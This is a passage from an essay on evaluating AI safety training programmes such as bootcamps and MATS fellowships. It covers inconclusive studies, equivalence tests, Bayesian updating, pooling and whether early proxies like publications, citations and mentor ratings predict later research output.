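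The large number of comparisons partly makes up for the small sample. If boot camps had improved all 115 outcomes by 0.2 SD, about 28 differences should have been significant in participants' favor, but none was. That is some evidence against a broad benefit. But every comparison involves the same 48 participants, and many of the outcomes overlap, so an unlucky sample could have lowered dozens of results at once. The count is also only weak evidence against a benefit limited to one or two skills.

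### The Carpentries' reply

The Carpentries is a volunteer organization that teaches researchers coding and data skills, often in two-day workshops. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, the organization's reply to the boot camp study, Word accepts that longer courses are better when possible, but argues that short ones are often the only practical option and that the study doesn't show they fail.

Word's first objection is that the 48 participants attended programs with different aims. If one program teaches statistics and another helps students settle in, both may succeed even though the average gain across all participants is small on both outcomes. This is a strong objection. Twenty-six of the 48 reported training in data analysis. If that training raised their skill by 0.4 SD and the other 22 gained nothing, the average gain would be only 0.22 SD, half of what the study could reliably detect.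 Comparing just those 26 with the nonparticipants would have helped, but the minimum detectable effect would still have been 0.58 SD.

Word also points out that PhD students go on to years of other teaching, which may cover the same material and swamp any effect of the boot camp. That could explain the result, but if students who skipped the boot camps catch up within a year, a university that pays for them still gets little lasting benefit. Word's point matters more for people who will get no further teaching, such as a software engineer who attends an AI safety bootcamp and then looks for a job. The boot camp study may be a better guide for someone who goes straight into a research fellowship.

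The two-year limit is a problem for some outcomes but not others. Few PhD students have published much by then, and in the CeMENT trial of mentoring for economists, the effect on publications took more than a year to become clear. But two years should be long enough for a boot camp to improve someone's writing about experiments. Word does not mention that some participants attended in the summer after their first year, so they may have submitted their first-year writing before they had any training.

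Word's remaining concern is that students volunteered for the courses and for the study. If the most motivated students attended, they should have done better even without training, which would make the null result stronger evidence against boot camps. If departments sent students who were struggling, the study could have missed a real benefit. Feldon and colleagues adjusted for undergraduate research experience and some demographic differences but could not rule out either kind of selection.

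The Carpentries has weaker evidence than the study it criticizes. In a survey of 530 past learners, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had been taught, and 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Word reasonably argues that people can judge their own confidence and work habits better than their skill, but the survey had no comparison group.

Overall, the boot camp study makes a large, broad and lasting benefit unlikely. It leaves open the modest effects that most successful training has.

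### A null result that answered its question

A larger study of PhD students produced a more useful null result. The National Institutes of Health paid universities to offer career panels, workshops and internships, and some faculty feared that these would distract students from research. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues, 2021) compared participants with nonparticipants at ten institutions.

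| Outcome | Students | Difference for participants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to degree | 1,742 | 1.6 months shorter | 3.7 months shorter to 0.5 months longer |
| Publications | 1,698 | 0.09 fewer | 0.65 fewer to 0.48 more |
| First-author publications | 1,698 | 0.03 fewer | 0.26 fewer to 0.21 more |

The researchers were looking for harm, and wanted their study to be able to detect a delay of three months. The interval excludes delays of more than about two weeks, which addresses the faculty's main concern. They set a looser threshold for publications, a loss of one whole paper. An earlier study they cite found an average of 2.9 papers per graduate, so a loss of 0.65 papers would be more than a fifth of the average.

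The abstract's claim of "no differences" in either outcome is too strong. Participants may well have finished three months sooner, for example. Students also chose whether to take part, and each institution defined participation in its own way. If well-organized students were more likely to sign up, they might have finished even sooner without the extra activities.

### Comparing the interval with the smallest effect of interest

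A funder needs to compare the confidence interval with both zero and the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would justify the program's cost. For example, if a bootcamp costs $8,000 per participant and the funder would pay $100,000 for each additional person in the field, the bootcamp must raise the share of participants who enter the field by at least 8 percentage points. The funder should calculate this threshold before seeing any results.

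Suppose that the outcome is a skill test and the smallest effect of interest is 0.2 SD. These are four possible results:

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | What the funder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.31 to 0.31 | Very little |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 | The program is not worth its cost |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.22 | The program helps, but probably not enough |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.45 | The program is worth its cost |

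The first two results have the same estimate and neither is significant, but only the second is a reason to close the program. The first result has the same standard error as the boot camp study. A study would need about 1,600 people, half of them participants, to get a standard error of 0.05.

Researchers often report inconclusive results in the same way as evidence of no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* found that more than 72% of abstracts reporting a statistically insignificant result in top economics journals describe it as showing no meaningful relationship. *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* (2019) notes that education researchers use "null" both for programs with no impact and for studies whose estimates are unreliable.

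### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test is a formal way to show that an effect is too small to matter. It starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. In both cases, researchers look for evidence against the starting assumption.

With limits of −0.2 and 0.2 SD, the evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. Both must be significant at the 5% level, so the estimate must be more than 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. For an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.16, the distance to each limit is:

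0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25 standard errors

The equivalence test fails, with a p-value of 0.11. The estimate also fails the ordinary significance test, so it doesn't show whether the program works. A quick way to check equivalence is to see whether the 90% interval lies entirely between the limits. Here the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.26, which extends beyond them.

The boot camp study could not have passed this test however many nonparticipants it had followed. With 48 participants, its standard error can't fall below 0.144, and passing requires a standard error below 0.122 even if the estimate is exactly zero. A study divided equally between participants and nonparticipants needs about 860 people to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. If the evaluator only wants to rule out a benefit of 0.2 SD, and not harm, about 620 people are enough for the same chance.

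Researchers have to fix the equivalence limits in advance, because anyone who has seen the 90% interval can choose limits just outside it. With limits of 0.3 SD, for instance, an estimate of zero from the boot camp study would pass the equivalence test. A study with high power still needs the test. According to *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), it is a logical error to conclude that an effect is zero because a large study found nothing significant. A large study's estimate can just miss significance while its interval includes effects worth having.

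A dispute about a school trial shows how much the choice of limit matters. Jordan Rickles and colleagues randomly assigned students who had failed algebra to retake it online or in a classroom. The trial included more than 1,200 ninth graders at 17 Chicago schools, according to the Fordham Institute's *Using online courses for credit recovery*. The researchers found no significant differences in later credits or graduation. Education Week (2018) reported that classroom teaching helped students no more than online teaching.

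In a technical comment, White argued that Rickles and colleagues had wrongly treated a lack of significance as proof of no effect. White thought they should have used an equivalence test, or at least reported how uncertain their estimates were. Rickles and colleagues replied that they had designed the trial to find out whether the online course was better, and that their statement about similar outcomes described the students in the trial. But they agreed with White about the uncertainty and published the missing intervals.

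For mathematics credits, the 90% interval ran from −0.35 to 0.08. Rickles and colleagues considered differences of less than half a credit unimportant, so they counted the two courses as equivalent. A limit of a quarter of a credit would have reversed that result, and the researchers named their limit only after seeing the data. For graduation, the interval included differences of 5 percentage points in either direction, which they agreed might be large enough to matter. They still thought equivalence the most plausible conclusion, since the estimate was close to zero and students had earned similar numbers of credits. That may be right, but White's objection still applies to graduation, because even 1,200 students were too few to rule out a difference that a school district would care about.

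### Updating an earlier estimate

Intervals and equivalence tests use only the data from one study, but a funder usually already knows something about similar programs. A Bayesian analysis combines that knowledge with the study's data. It starts with a prior, which describes how large the effect seemed likely to be before the study was run, and gives more weight to the prior or the new estimate depending on which is more precise.

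Suppose that a funder expects a bootcamp to raise skill by 0.15 SD, with an SD of 0.10 for the uncertainty in that figure. A study the size of the boot camp study then estimates an effect of zero. Each number gets a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty, which is 100 for the prior (1/0.10²) and 39 for the study (1/0.16²):

Updated estimate = (100 × 0.15 + 39 × 0) / (100 + 39) = 0.11 SD

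The uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.085. The funder should now put the chance that the effect is 0.2 SD or more at about 14%, down from 31% before the study. The null result makes the program look somewhat worse, but a small benefit is still the best guess. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.05 would have lowered that best guess to 0.03 SD.

People who start with different priors will disagree about what the study shows. An enthusiast who expected 0.5 SD, give or take 0.2, should come down to about 0.20 SD. To limit wishful thinking, the US Department of Education published *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022), which bases the prior on the effects found in earlier evaluations. Researchers report the ordinary estimate next to the updated one, as CREATE Adult Skills' *Researcher Guide on Interpreting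 Impacts* explains. AI safety has no such collection of past effects. Kraft's median of 0.10 SD is a reasonable starting point, and a prior of 0.15 SD allows for fellowships and bootcamps being more intensive than most school programs.

The calculation also assumes the study is unbiased. If selection could easily have shifted the result by 0.1 SD in either direction, the standard error should rise from 0.16 to about 0.19, which raises the updated estimate from 0.11 to 0.12.

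### Why significant results from small studies mislead

A small study is no more trustworthy when it does find something, since a small effect reaches significance only if the estimate exaggerates it. With a standard error of 0.16, an estimate must be above 0.31 SD or below −0.31. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate the size of the problem. The evaluator assumes a plausible true effect, taken from other research, and works out what significant results would look like if many people repeated the study. For a study with the precision of the boot camp study, the answers are:

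| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration when significant | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6% | 7.6 times | 19% |
| 0.10 SD | 10% | 3.9 times | 5% |
| 0.20 SD | 24% | 2.0 times | 0.3% |
| 0.45 SD | 80% | 1.1 times | Close to 0% |

Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Polls in that election had moved by only about 7 points, so they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a significant result would exaggerate it nearly tenfold on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

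Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, criticizes this approach and considers the wrong-sign calculation incoherent. Lakens would rather teach researchers to look at the smallest estimate that could have been significant, here 0.31 SD. Gelman replied that the calculations rest on strong assumptions but are useful wherever people select results by significance. Both agree that such selection inflates effect estimates.

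### Why power based on the observed effect adds nothing

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power using the effect they have just estimated. This "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. An estimate with a p-value of 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and one with a higher p-value has less. Every null result therefore looks underpowered, however large the study.

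The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated trials of 800 people. The true effect was 0.2 SD and the true power was 81%, but the trials that missed the effect had an average observed power of only 30%. In a second set of simulations, the true effect was 0.05 SD and the true power was 11%. One of those trials estimated an effect of −0.19 SD with an observed power of 78%, which a researcher could have used to defend a result with the wrong sign. For the same reason, Gelman (2018), in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*, opposed a proposal to make surgical researchers report observed power.

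A simulation by Feldon and colleagues has a similar weakness. For each result with a p-value of 0.1 or less, they generated 5,000 datasets the same size as their own, and more than 73% showed no significant difference. They took this as a sign that chance did not explain their findings, but a study with too few people also finds no significant difference most of the time.

Evaluators can still usefully calculate power after a study if they choose the effect independently of the study's estimate, as Brandt and colleagues did with their three-month delay. They can also safely report the minimum detectable effect, because it depends on the standard error and not on the estimate.

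### Pooling small studies

Several inconclusive studies can add up to a clear answer. Suppose that ten bootcamps each run a study with a standard error of 0.16, and that the true effect is 0.15 SD everywhere. Each study has a 15% chance of a significant benefit, so perhaps one or two of the ten will find one. Someone who counted the significant results would conclude that bootcamps rarely work. Averaging the ten estimates gives a standard error of:

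0.16 / √10 = 0.05

If the average comes out at 0.15 SD, its 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.25, which excludes zero.

Research on business training followed this pattern. McKenzie and Woodruff (2013) reviewed randomized trials of courses for small firms in developing countries and warned that most of the trials had very low statistical power. Only one of the 13 trials found a significant increase in profits, and only two found a significant increase in sales, as McKenzie recounts in the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for “business training doesn’t work”*. Many readers ignored the warning and concluded that the training was useless.

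*Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) later combined the old trials with newer ones. On average, training raised profits by 10.1% (interval 4.1 to 16.1) and sales by 4.7% (0.2 to 9.2). The intervals of almost every individual study included these averages, so the early null results did not contradict them. However, the newer trials got most of the weight, and some of the early ones were too imprecise to contribute much, so pooling can't fully replace larger studies.

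McKenzie also considered how large an effect to expect. A typical course lasts five days, about a thirtieth of a school year, and a full year of school raises earnings by about 7.6% in the average developing country. Even if business training were twenty times as effective per day as school, it would raise profits by only about 5%. Most of the trials could not have detected a gain that small, although it would be a good return. *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds further trials and puts the average gain in profits at 10.7%. It calculates that a firm earning $100 a month would recover the typical $177 cost of a course within 18 months if its profits rose by 10%.

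Pooling the trials also produced a convincing null result on hiring, which governments often hope business training will increase. The average effect was zero workers per firm, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04. The World Bank's *Don’t count on business training to generate a lot of jobs* explains that an extra $5 to $10 a month in profit is rarely enough to pay an employee. Most of the trials followed firms for only a year or two, so later hiring remains possible.

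AI safety programs could pool their results in the same way if they measured the same outcomes and published every estimate with its standard error. Publishing only the significant results would inflate the pooled estimate. In the example of the ten bootcamps, those results would average nearly 0.4 SD, more than twice the true effect. Pooling also can't remove a selection bias that all the studies share.

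The bootcamps may also differ in how well they work. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval for the average effect widens slightly, to about 0.03 to 0.27. A funder can then conclude that bootcamps help on average, but not that a particular one does.

### What to do after an inconclusive study

When the interval includes both zero and effects worth paying for, a funder should use the result to update the earlier estimate of the program's effect, and fund the program if the new estimate is above the smallest effect of interest. It would be a mistake to close the program just because the result was not significant, or to ignore the study. The funder should pay for more data only if the data could change the funding decision and a better decision would save more than the data costs to collect.

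Suppose a bootcamp costs $200,000 a year and is worth that much if it raises participants' skill by 0.10 SD on average, with larger effects worth proportionally more. After the null result in the Bayesian example, the funder's estimate is 0.11 SD. That is just enough to justify continuing, but there is about a 46% chance that the true effect is below 0.10 SD and the bootcamp is worth less than it costs.

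A new study with 240 people, half of them participants, would have a standard error of 0.13 and roughly a 43% chance of pushing the estimate below 0.10, leading the funder to stop. Averaged over its possible results, the study would improve the funder's decision by about $30,000 a year. If it cost $50,000, it would pay for itself once the results had guided two years of funding. It would not be worth running if the bootcamp was about to close or change its curriculum.

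If the bootcamp were cheap enough to be worth funding at an effect of 0.02 SD, the same study would be worth only about $1,000 a year, because hardly any plausible result would lead the funder to stop funding it. The funder should then keep paying for the bootcamp and spend the research money on studying a program whose estimated effect is closer to its break-even point.

The funder should write down the prior and the break-even point before the first study. Otherwise, a program with enthusiastic supporters could keep its funding after any number of null results. In the original example, an identical second study, also with an estimate of zero, would lower the figure from 0.11 to 0.08 SD, and the funder should stop. But if the main doubt about the first study is selection bias, repeating it with more people would waste money. A smaller study that assigned places by lottery could be more informative.

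## Which early measures predict later research output

AI safety training programs aim to produce useful research, but a fellow's most important work may come five or ten years after the fellowship. A funder who has to decide next year whether to renew a grant needs a proxy, which is an early, measurable outcome used in place of a later one that matters more. The usual proxies are publications, citations, ratings, jobs and grants.

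### Why a good predictor can be a bad proxy

A useful proxy must predict how much good research people later produce, and a program that raises the proxy must increase that output as a result. Evaluators can check the prediction from career records alone. Checking the causal effect is much harder because it requires a fair comparison group and years of follow-up.

The best-known failure comes from cardiology. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. They had no evidence that this prevented deaths, according to a Japanese treatment guideline, the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. A trial then gave 1,498 patients either one of two such drugs or a placebo. The researchers stopped it after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs had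 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) found a milder version of this in teaching. The US Air Force Academy assigned students to calculus professors at random, gave every class the same exam, and required everyone to take more advanced courses afterward. Some professors raised calculus scores more than others, but their students did no better in the later courses. Carrell and West conclude that these professors harmed later performance, and report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings by effect on calculus scores and by effect on later scores. The underlying estimate is negative but not statistically significant, so a safer conclusion is that the higher calculus scores brought no visible benefit. One possible reason is that professors saw the exam in advance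 and some taught to it.

A bootcamp could make the same mistake with forum posts. People who post their research on forums probably go on to do more research than people who don't, because motivated people do both. If the bootcamp makes everyone write a post, the number of posts will rise, but the participants may be no more motivated or skilled than before.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

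Statisticians call a proxy of this kind a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to Prentice, who proposed a definition in 1989. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this, known as Prentice's criterion, is:

Y ⊥ W | S, X

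Here Y is later research output, W is whether someone took part in the program, S is the proxy and X is what the evaluator knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that Y is independent of W given S and X. If the criterion holds, fellows and non-fellows with the same background and the same publications at 18 months should produce equally good research on average over the next ten years. It fails if the fellows also made contacts who will lead to better projects later.

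A single early measure is unlikely to capture everything a program does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measures into one prediction of later output. The prediction is based on a separate group of people whose early measures and later output are both known. In the simplest version, the evaluator multiplies the program's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the prediction, then adds up the results.

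Suppose that, among people who entered AI safety some years ago, a project rating 1 SD higher goes with 0.3 SD more research output later, and having a research job at 18 months goes with 0.5 SD more. If a fellowship raises project ratings by 0.2 SD and the share with research jobs by 10 percentage points, its estimated effect on later output is:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.11 SD

This estimate assumes that the comparison of early measures is free of selection bias, that the early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion, and that early measures relate to later output in the same way for the fellows as they did for the older researchers. The third assumption is doubtful in AI safety, where a first paper in 2021 required very different work from one in 2026.

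Talent can also distort the index. If talented people both publish early and do good research later, the weight on early papers partly reflects talent, and the index overstates the benefit of any extra papers the program produces. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the early measure and worsens the later outcome. The index can also understate a program's effect, because it leaves out any benefit that the early measures miss.

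The method has done fairly well where researchers could check it. Athey and colleagues used data from a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early outcomes predict later ones. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the program's true effect over nine years. The standard error for employment was also 35% smaller than when they used the actual long-term outcomes.

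In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a similar check on nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, and its standard errors were about half the usual size. They suggest reading the result as a reasonable lower bound. An error of 0.05 SD is half the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials.

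Job training is also an easier case than research, because early and late employment are the same outcome at different dates, while a fellow's first paper is a different outcome from a research agenda that matters ten years later. Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. To contribute to one, or to test Prentice's criterion, an AI safety program would need both early measures and later output for each participant and each member of a fair comparison group.

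Medical researchers also check across many trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the final outcome. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance that an association among individual patients is not sufficient on its own. The equivalent for AI safety would be a graph with one point per fellowship, showing its effect on early publications against its effect on later research. None of the 17 programs in the 2026 audit had published a comparison group, so their published results can't provide any of these points.

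### What MATS's selection data show

The most direct evidence from AI safety concerns only prediction and comes from a May 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process. The analysis is unsigned and seems to be partly machine-written. Its samples are small, and its text sometimes doesn't match its tables. The table below covers three cohorts from before summer 2026. It shows rank correlations, which don't depend on how people used the scales.

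| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Variance in mentors' ratings explained by application features | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Research-plan score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Research-plan score and number of later publications (correlation) | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

The coding test predicted which applicants were admitted. In each cohort, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70 to 78% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, compared with 50% if the test predicted nothing. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test did not predict how highly mentors would rate fellows during the program. Each correlation between test scores and mentor ratings comes from only 57 to 71 fellows. Combining them gives about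 −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.06, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

Using everything in the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that these features explain less than 25% of the variance in ratings, but its table gives 34% for one cohort and 26% for another. Those figures are probably too high. The model for cohort 9 used at least seven features to predict the ratings of 55 people, and seven features unrelated to the ratings would explain about 13% of the variance by chance.

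Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variance in the four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, a single factor would account for about 25%. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything. But real ability could produce the same pattern, since someone who learns quickly may be good at all four. Ratings from experts who don't know the fellows would help distinguish these explanations.

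Fellows also write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. Across the three cohorts, the average correlation between these scores and the number of later publications is about 0.01, with an interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.13. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* describes the correlations with later publications as "modest but generally positive", but "zero" would be more accurate. Few fellows in cohort 9 had published anything yet, so that cohort adds little evidence. The other two cohorts show no sign that better plans led to more papers, although better plans might have improved the papers' quality.

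### Why predictors look weak among the people a program admits

These weak correlations come only from people MATS admitted. A score that separates strong applicants from weak ones may do little to distinguish among the strong ones, a problem statisticians call range restriction. The correlations therefore don't show that MATS could ignore its applications.

Suppose that an application score has a correlation of 0.5 with later research output among all applicants, and that both have an SD of 1. The score then explains 0.25 of the variance in output (0.5²), and other things explain the remaining 0.75. A program admits roughly the top tenth by score, so the admitted people's scores spread only 0.4 times as widely. The score now contributes 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04 to the variance in their output, while the other influences still contribute 0.75. The correlation among admitted people is:

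√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.75)) = 0.225

The score is just as informative about applicants as before, but the correlation has fallen by more than half. An evaluator would need about 150 people to detect it reliably, compared with about 30 if everyone had got in. With 70 fellows, the evaluator would miss it more than half the time.

Selecting applicants on several qualities can lower the correlation further. An applicant with a poor coding score gets into MATS only if they are impressive in some other way, such as having good research ideas. Among fellows, low coding scores may therefore go with better ideas, which could make a useful coding test appear unrelated to later research output, or even negatively related to it.

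This problem affects a widely discussed result from an introductory effective altruism program at Yale University. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside compared fellows' interview scores with their later involvement in the student group. The correlations for four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. Commenters objected that the group had admitted only about 15 of the 22 to 40 people interviewed each time, and couldn't know how involved the others would have become. McCurdy replied that some cohorts had rejected few people, which is a fair answer for those cohorts. But with about 15 fellows in each cohort, the confidence intervals were very wide, and one ran from −0.67 to 0.66. Combining all four gives an interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.24, which just includes the 0.225 in the example.

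The Yale group kept its interviews but reasonably stopped using the scores to choose among applicants, and planned to accept everyone above a minimum standard. That would also allow a better test of whether the scores predict outcomes, because the people accepted would have a much wider range of scores. But the outcome it measured was loyalty to a student group, with the group's president at the top of the scale, so the result is very weak evidence about what predicts research output.

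A much larger study, *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), examined programs that train doctors to become researchers by combining a medical degree with a PhD. It used data on 4,659 alumni and more detailed records for 593 people from two universities. College grades, entrance test scores and years between college and medical school did not predict who would finish quickly or later work in research. In the detailed records, admissions committees' overall scores did not help predict who would drop out. An earlier Vanderbilt University study, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, found that test scores did not predict publications either. Both studies cover only people who were admitted, a limitation noted in both papers.

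Brass and colleagues also found that adding the number and prominence of people's PhD papers did not improve predictions of where 255 alumni would work. This is a reason for caution about judging a fellowship by its first few papers, but the outcome measure was crude. It counted any job in academia, government research or the drug industry as a success, and about 80% of the alumni in the national data had one. Early papers might still predict who does the best research within those jobs.

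Some differences in average test scores between successful and unsuccessful alumni were statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much to predict an individual's career. An evaluator compares the averages of large groups and doesn't need to tell individuals apart as an admissions committee does, so a weaker proxy may be enough. For example, a measure with a correlation of 0.2 is a poor guide to one fellow's future but may be useful for comparing 400 fellows with 400 similar people.

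### Publications

Publications are public, so an evaluator can count them for both participants and near-miss applicants. The main practical difficulty is that papers take time to appear, as records in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* show. For cohorts 5 to 8, the table combines the two groups that MATS lists separately.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Published at least once | Average citations per fellow |
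|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

Fellows in cohort 9 had about six months to publish, and those in cohort 6 had about two years. The share who have published probably levels off between one and two years after the program, so a count at six months mostly measures who had nearly finished a paper. Evaluators should count everyone's papers over the same period after the admission decision, and keep counting for at least three years if they can.

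Application features predicted moderately well which fellows would publish, although MATS tested the predictions on the same people it had used to build them. For cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was reviewers' rating of the applicant's earlier publications. Someone who has published before is likely to do so again with or without a fellowship, so an evaluator should adjust for earlier papers.

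Paper counts also mean different things in different fields. MATS takes fellows in theory, policy and experimental work, and a policy researcher's most valuable product may be a private memo to a government. Suppose experimental fellows average three papers and policy fellows average half a paper. If a program moved from all experimental fellows to an even mix of the two, its average would fall from 3 to 1.75, even if everyone's work was as good as before. Comparing people only with others in the same field avoids this problem.

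A program that knows its funder counts papers can easily raise its count by splitting one project into three papers or adding every fellow in an office as an author. Crediting each of five co-authors with a fifth of a paper removes the reward for adding names, but not the reward for splitting projects. Asking each person to nominate their best two papers for expert review removes both rewards.

AI-written text makes paper counts even less reliable. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that after researchers appeared to start using AI to write, their output rose by about a third on the main preprint server for physics and computer science, and by more than half on servers for biology and social science. Polished writing also stopped being a good sign in papers that seemed to be AI-assisted, where more complex language went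 with a lower chance of journal publication, the reverse of the usual pattern.

An increase of a third in paper counts could easily exceed the effect of a fellowship. If researchers average three papers with an SD of three, that increase is one paper, or 0.33 SD. A program that compared its 2026 fellows with its 2023 fellows could mistake better AI tools for better training. A comparison group from the same year solves that problem, because both groups have the same tools. But a comparison group doesn't help if the program itself teaches people to write papers faster with AI, since the fellows' count would then rise whether or not their research improved.

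There is limited but encouraging evidence that raising early publications leads to lasting gains. In the CeMENT trial, the gap in publications between women who won a workshop place by lottery and those who did not was small after one year and grew over the next four years. An evaluator relying on the first-year gap would have correctly predicted which group would publish more but badly underestimated the later gap.

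### Citations

Citations are some evidence of whether other researchers found a paper useful, which a count of papers is not. But they take even longer to accumulate. The average fellow in cohort 5 has about 20 times as many citations as the average fellow in cohort 9, probably mostly because cohort 5 has had more time. An evaluator could count only the citations each paper receives in its first two years, but would then have to wait for the paper and another two years.

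Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. A paper on language models has far more potential readers than one on the theory of AI agents, and a paper on making AI systems more capable may attract more citations than one on making them safer. A program judged by citations could therefore score higher by moving people away from the work it exists to support.

Early citations may predict later research output even if a program's effect on citations doesn't show its effect on later output. A fellow who writes a paper with a famous mentor will probably get more citations than an applicant who was narrowly rejected and writes an equally good paper alone. The fellowship has then increased the fellow's citations through the mentor's reputation, without improving the research.

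### Ratings by experts and mentors

An expert can judge a project within weeks, and can rate one excellent idea above five minor ones. If fellows and applicants who were narrowly rejected all do the same short project, and experts score it without knowing who did the work, as in the flawed-report test described earlier, the mentor's reputation can't affect the scores.

The main doubt is whether a short project predicts years of research. The research-plan scores at MATS are some evidence that it doesn't, though a plan is not a finished project and the number of papers is a poor measure of quality. In other kinds of training, work samples correlate only weakly with later job performance (0.18 in the meta-analysis by Alliger and colleagues).

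Expert scores predict later output weakly partly because experts disagree. Averaging scores from more experts can improve the prediction. If a project's true quality has a correlation of 0.6 with later output, but only half of the variance in one expert's scores reflects true quality, that expert's scores will have a correlation of 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42 with later output. Averaging the scores of four such experts raises the share of variance that reflects true quality to 80%, and the correlation to 0.54.

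AI systems could supply some of the extra ratings. *Just Ask the Model* compared ratings from GPT-5 Pro and expert reviewers on 60 working papers in economics and social science, using the same instructions for both. On overall quality, the model's ratings agreed with the experts' ratings at least as well as the experts' ratings agreed with one another. That makes the model a cheap additional rater, but experts and models could make the same mistakes, such as favoring fluent writing. An evaluator should first check AI ratings against expert ratings of safety research, and should keep human raters for the main result.

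Impressions from a single meeting are much less reliable than a blinded project. In LawrenceC's post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and guessed in retrospect how promising each had seemed when they first met. The changes between the old and new ratings had an SD of 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If the old and new ratings each had an SD of 1.2, their correlation would be only about 0.35. The true correlation may be even lower, because knowing how someone's career turned out can change how promising one remembers them being.

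Mentors often see a fellow for an hour a week over three months. MATS regards their ratings as a better guide than research-plan scores to how someone did in the program, and they may well be the best predictor of which fellows will succeed. MATS could test this by comparing its old ratings with fellows' later papers. But mentor ratings are almost useless for measuring the effect of a fellowship, because near-miss applicants don't have a mentor to rate them. Mentors also choose their own fellows and may want the program to look good. Their ratings are more useful for comparisons within a cohort, such as between fellows randomly offered extra coaching and those who weren't, provided that the mentors don't know who received it.

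### Jobs and funding

Full-time work on safety research 18 months after the admission decision is easy to check for almost everyone and closely tied to later output. A person's total research is the years they work multiplied by what they produce each year, and people who leave the field produce very little. If a program raises the share of participants with research jobs from 50% to 60%, and the additional researchers are as productive and stay as long as the rest, total research increases by 20%. If they are half as productive, the increase is 10%.

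Whether alumni get jobs is weak evidence of the quality of their work. The Dutch grants, for instance, advanced careers but had no visible effect on research. Programs can also easily inflate their job numbers, for example by hiring alumni as teaching assistants or counting three-month contracts. An evaluator can prevent this by counting only jobs outside the program that last at least a year.

Winning a research grant means someone outside the program thought the person's plans were worth funding. Grants also modestly increase output in other fields, as Jacob and Lefgren found for medical research. So a program that helps people win grants probably increases their research output a little, but much less than in proportion to the money.

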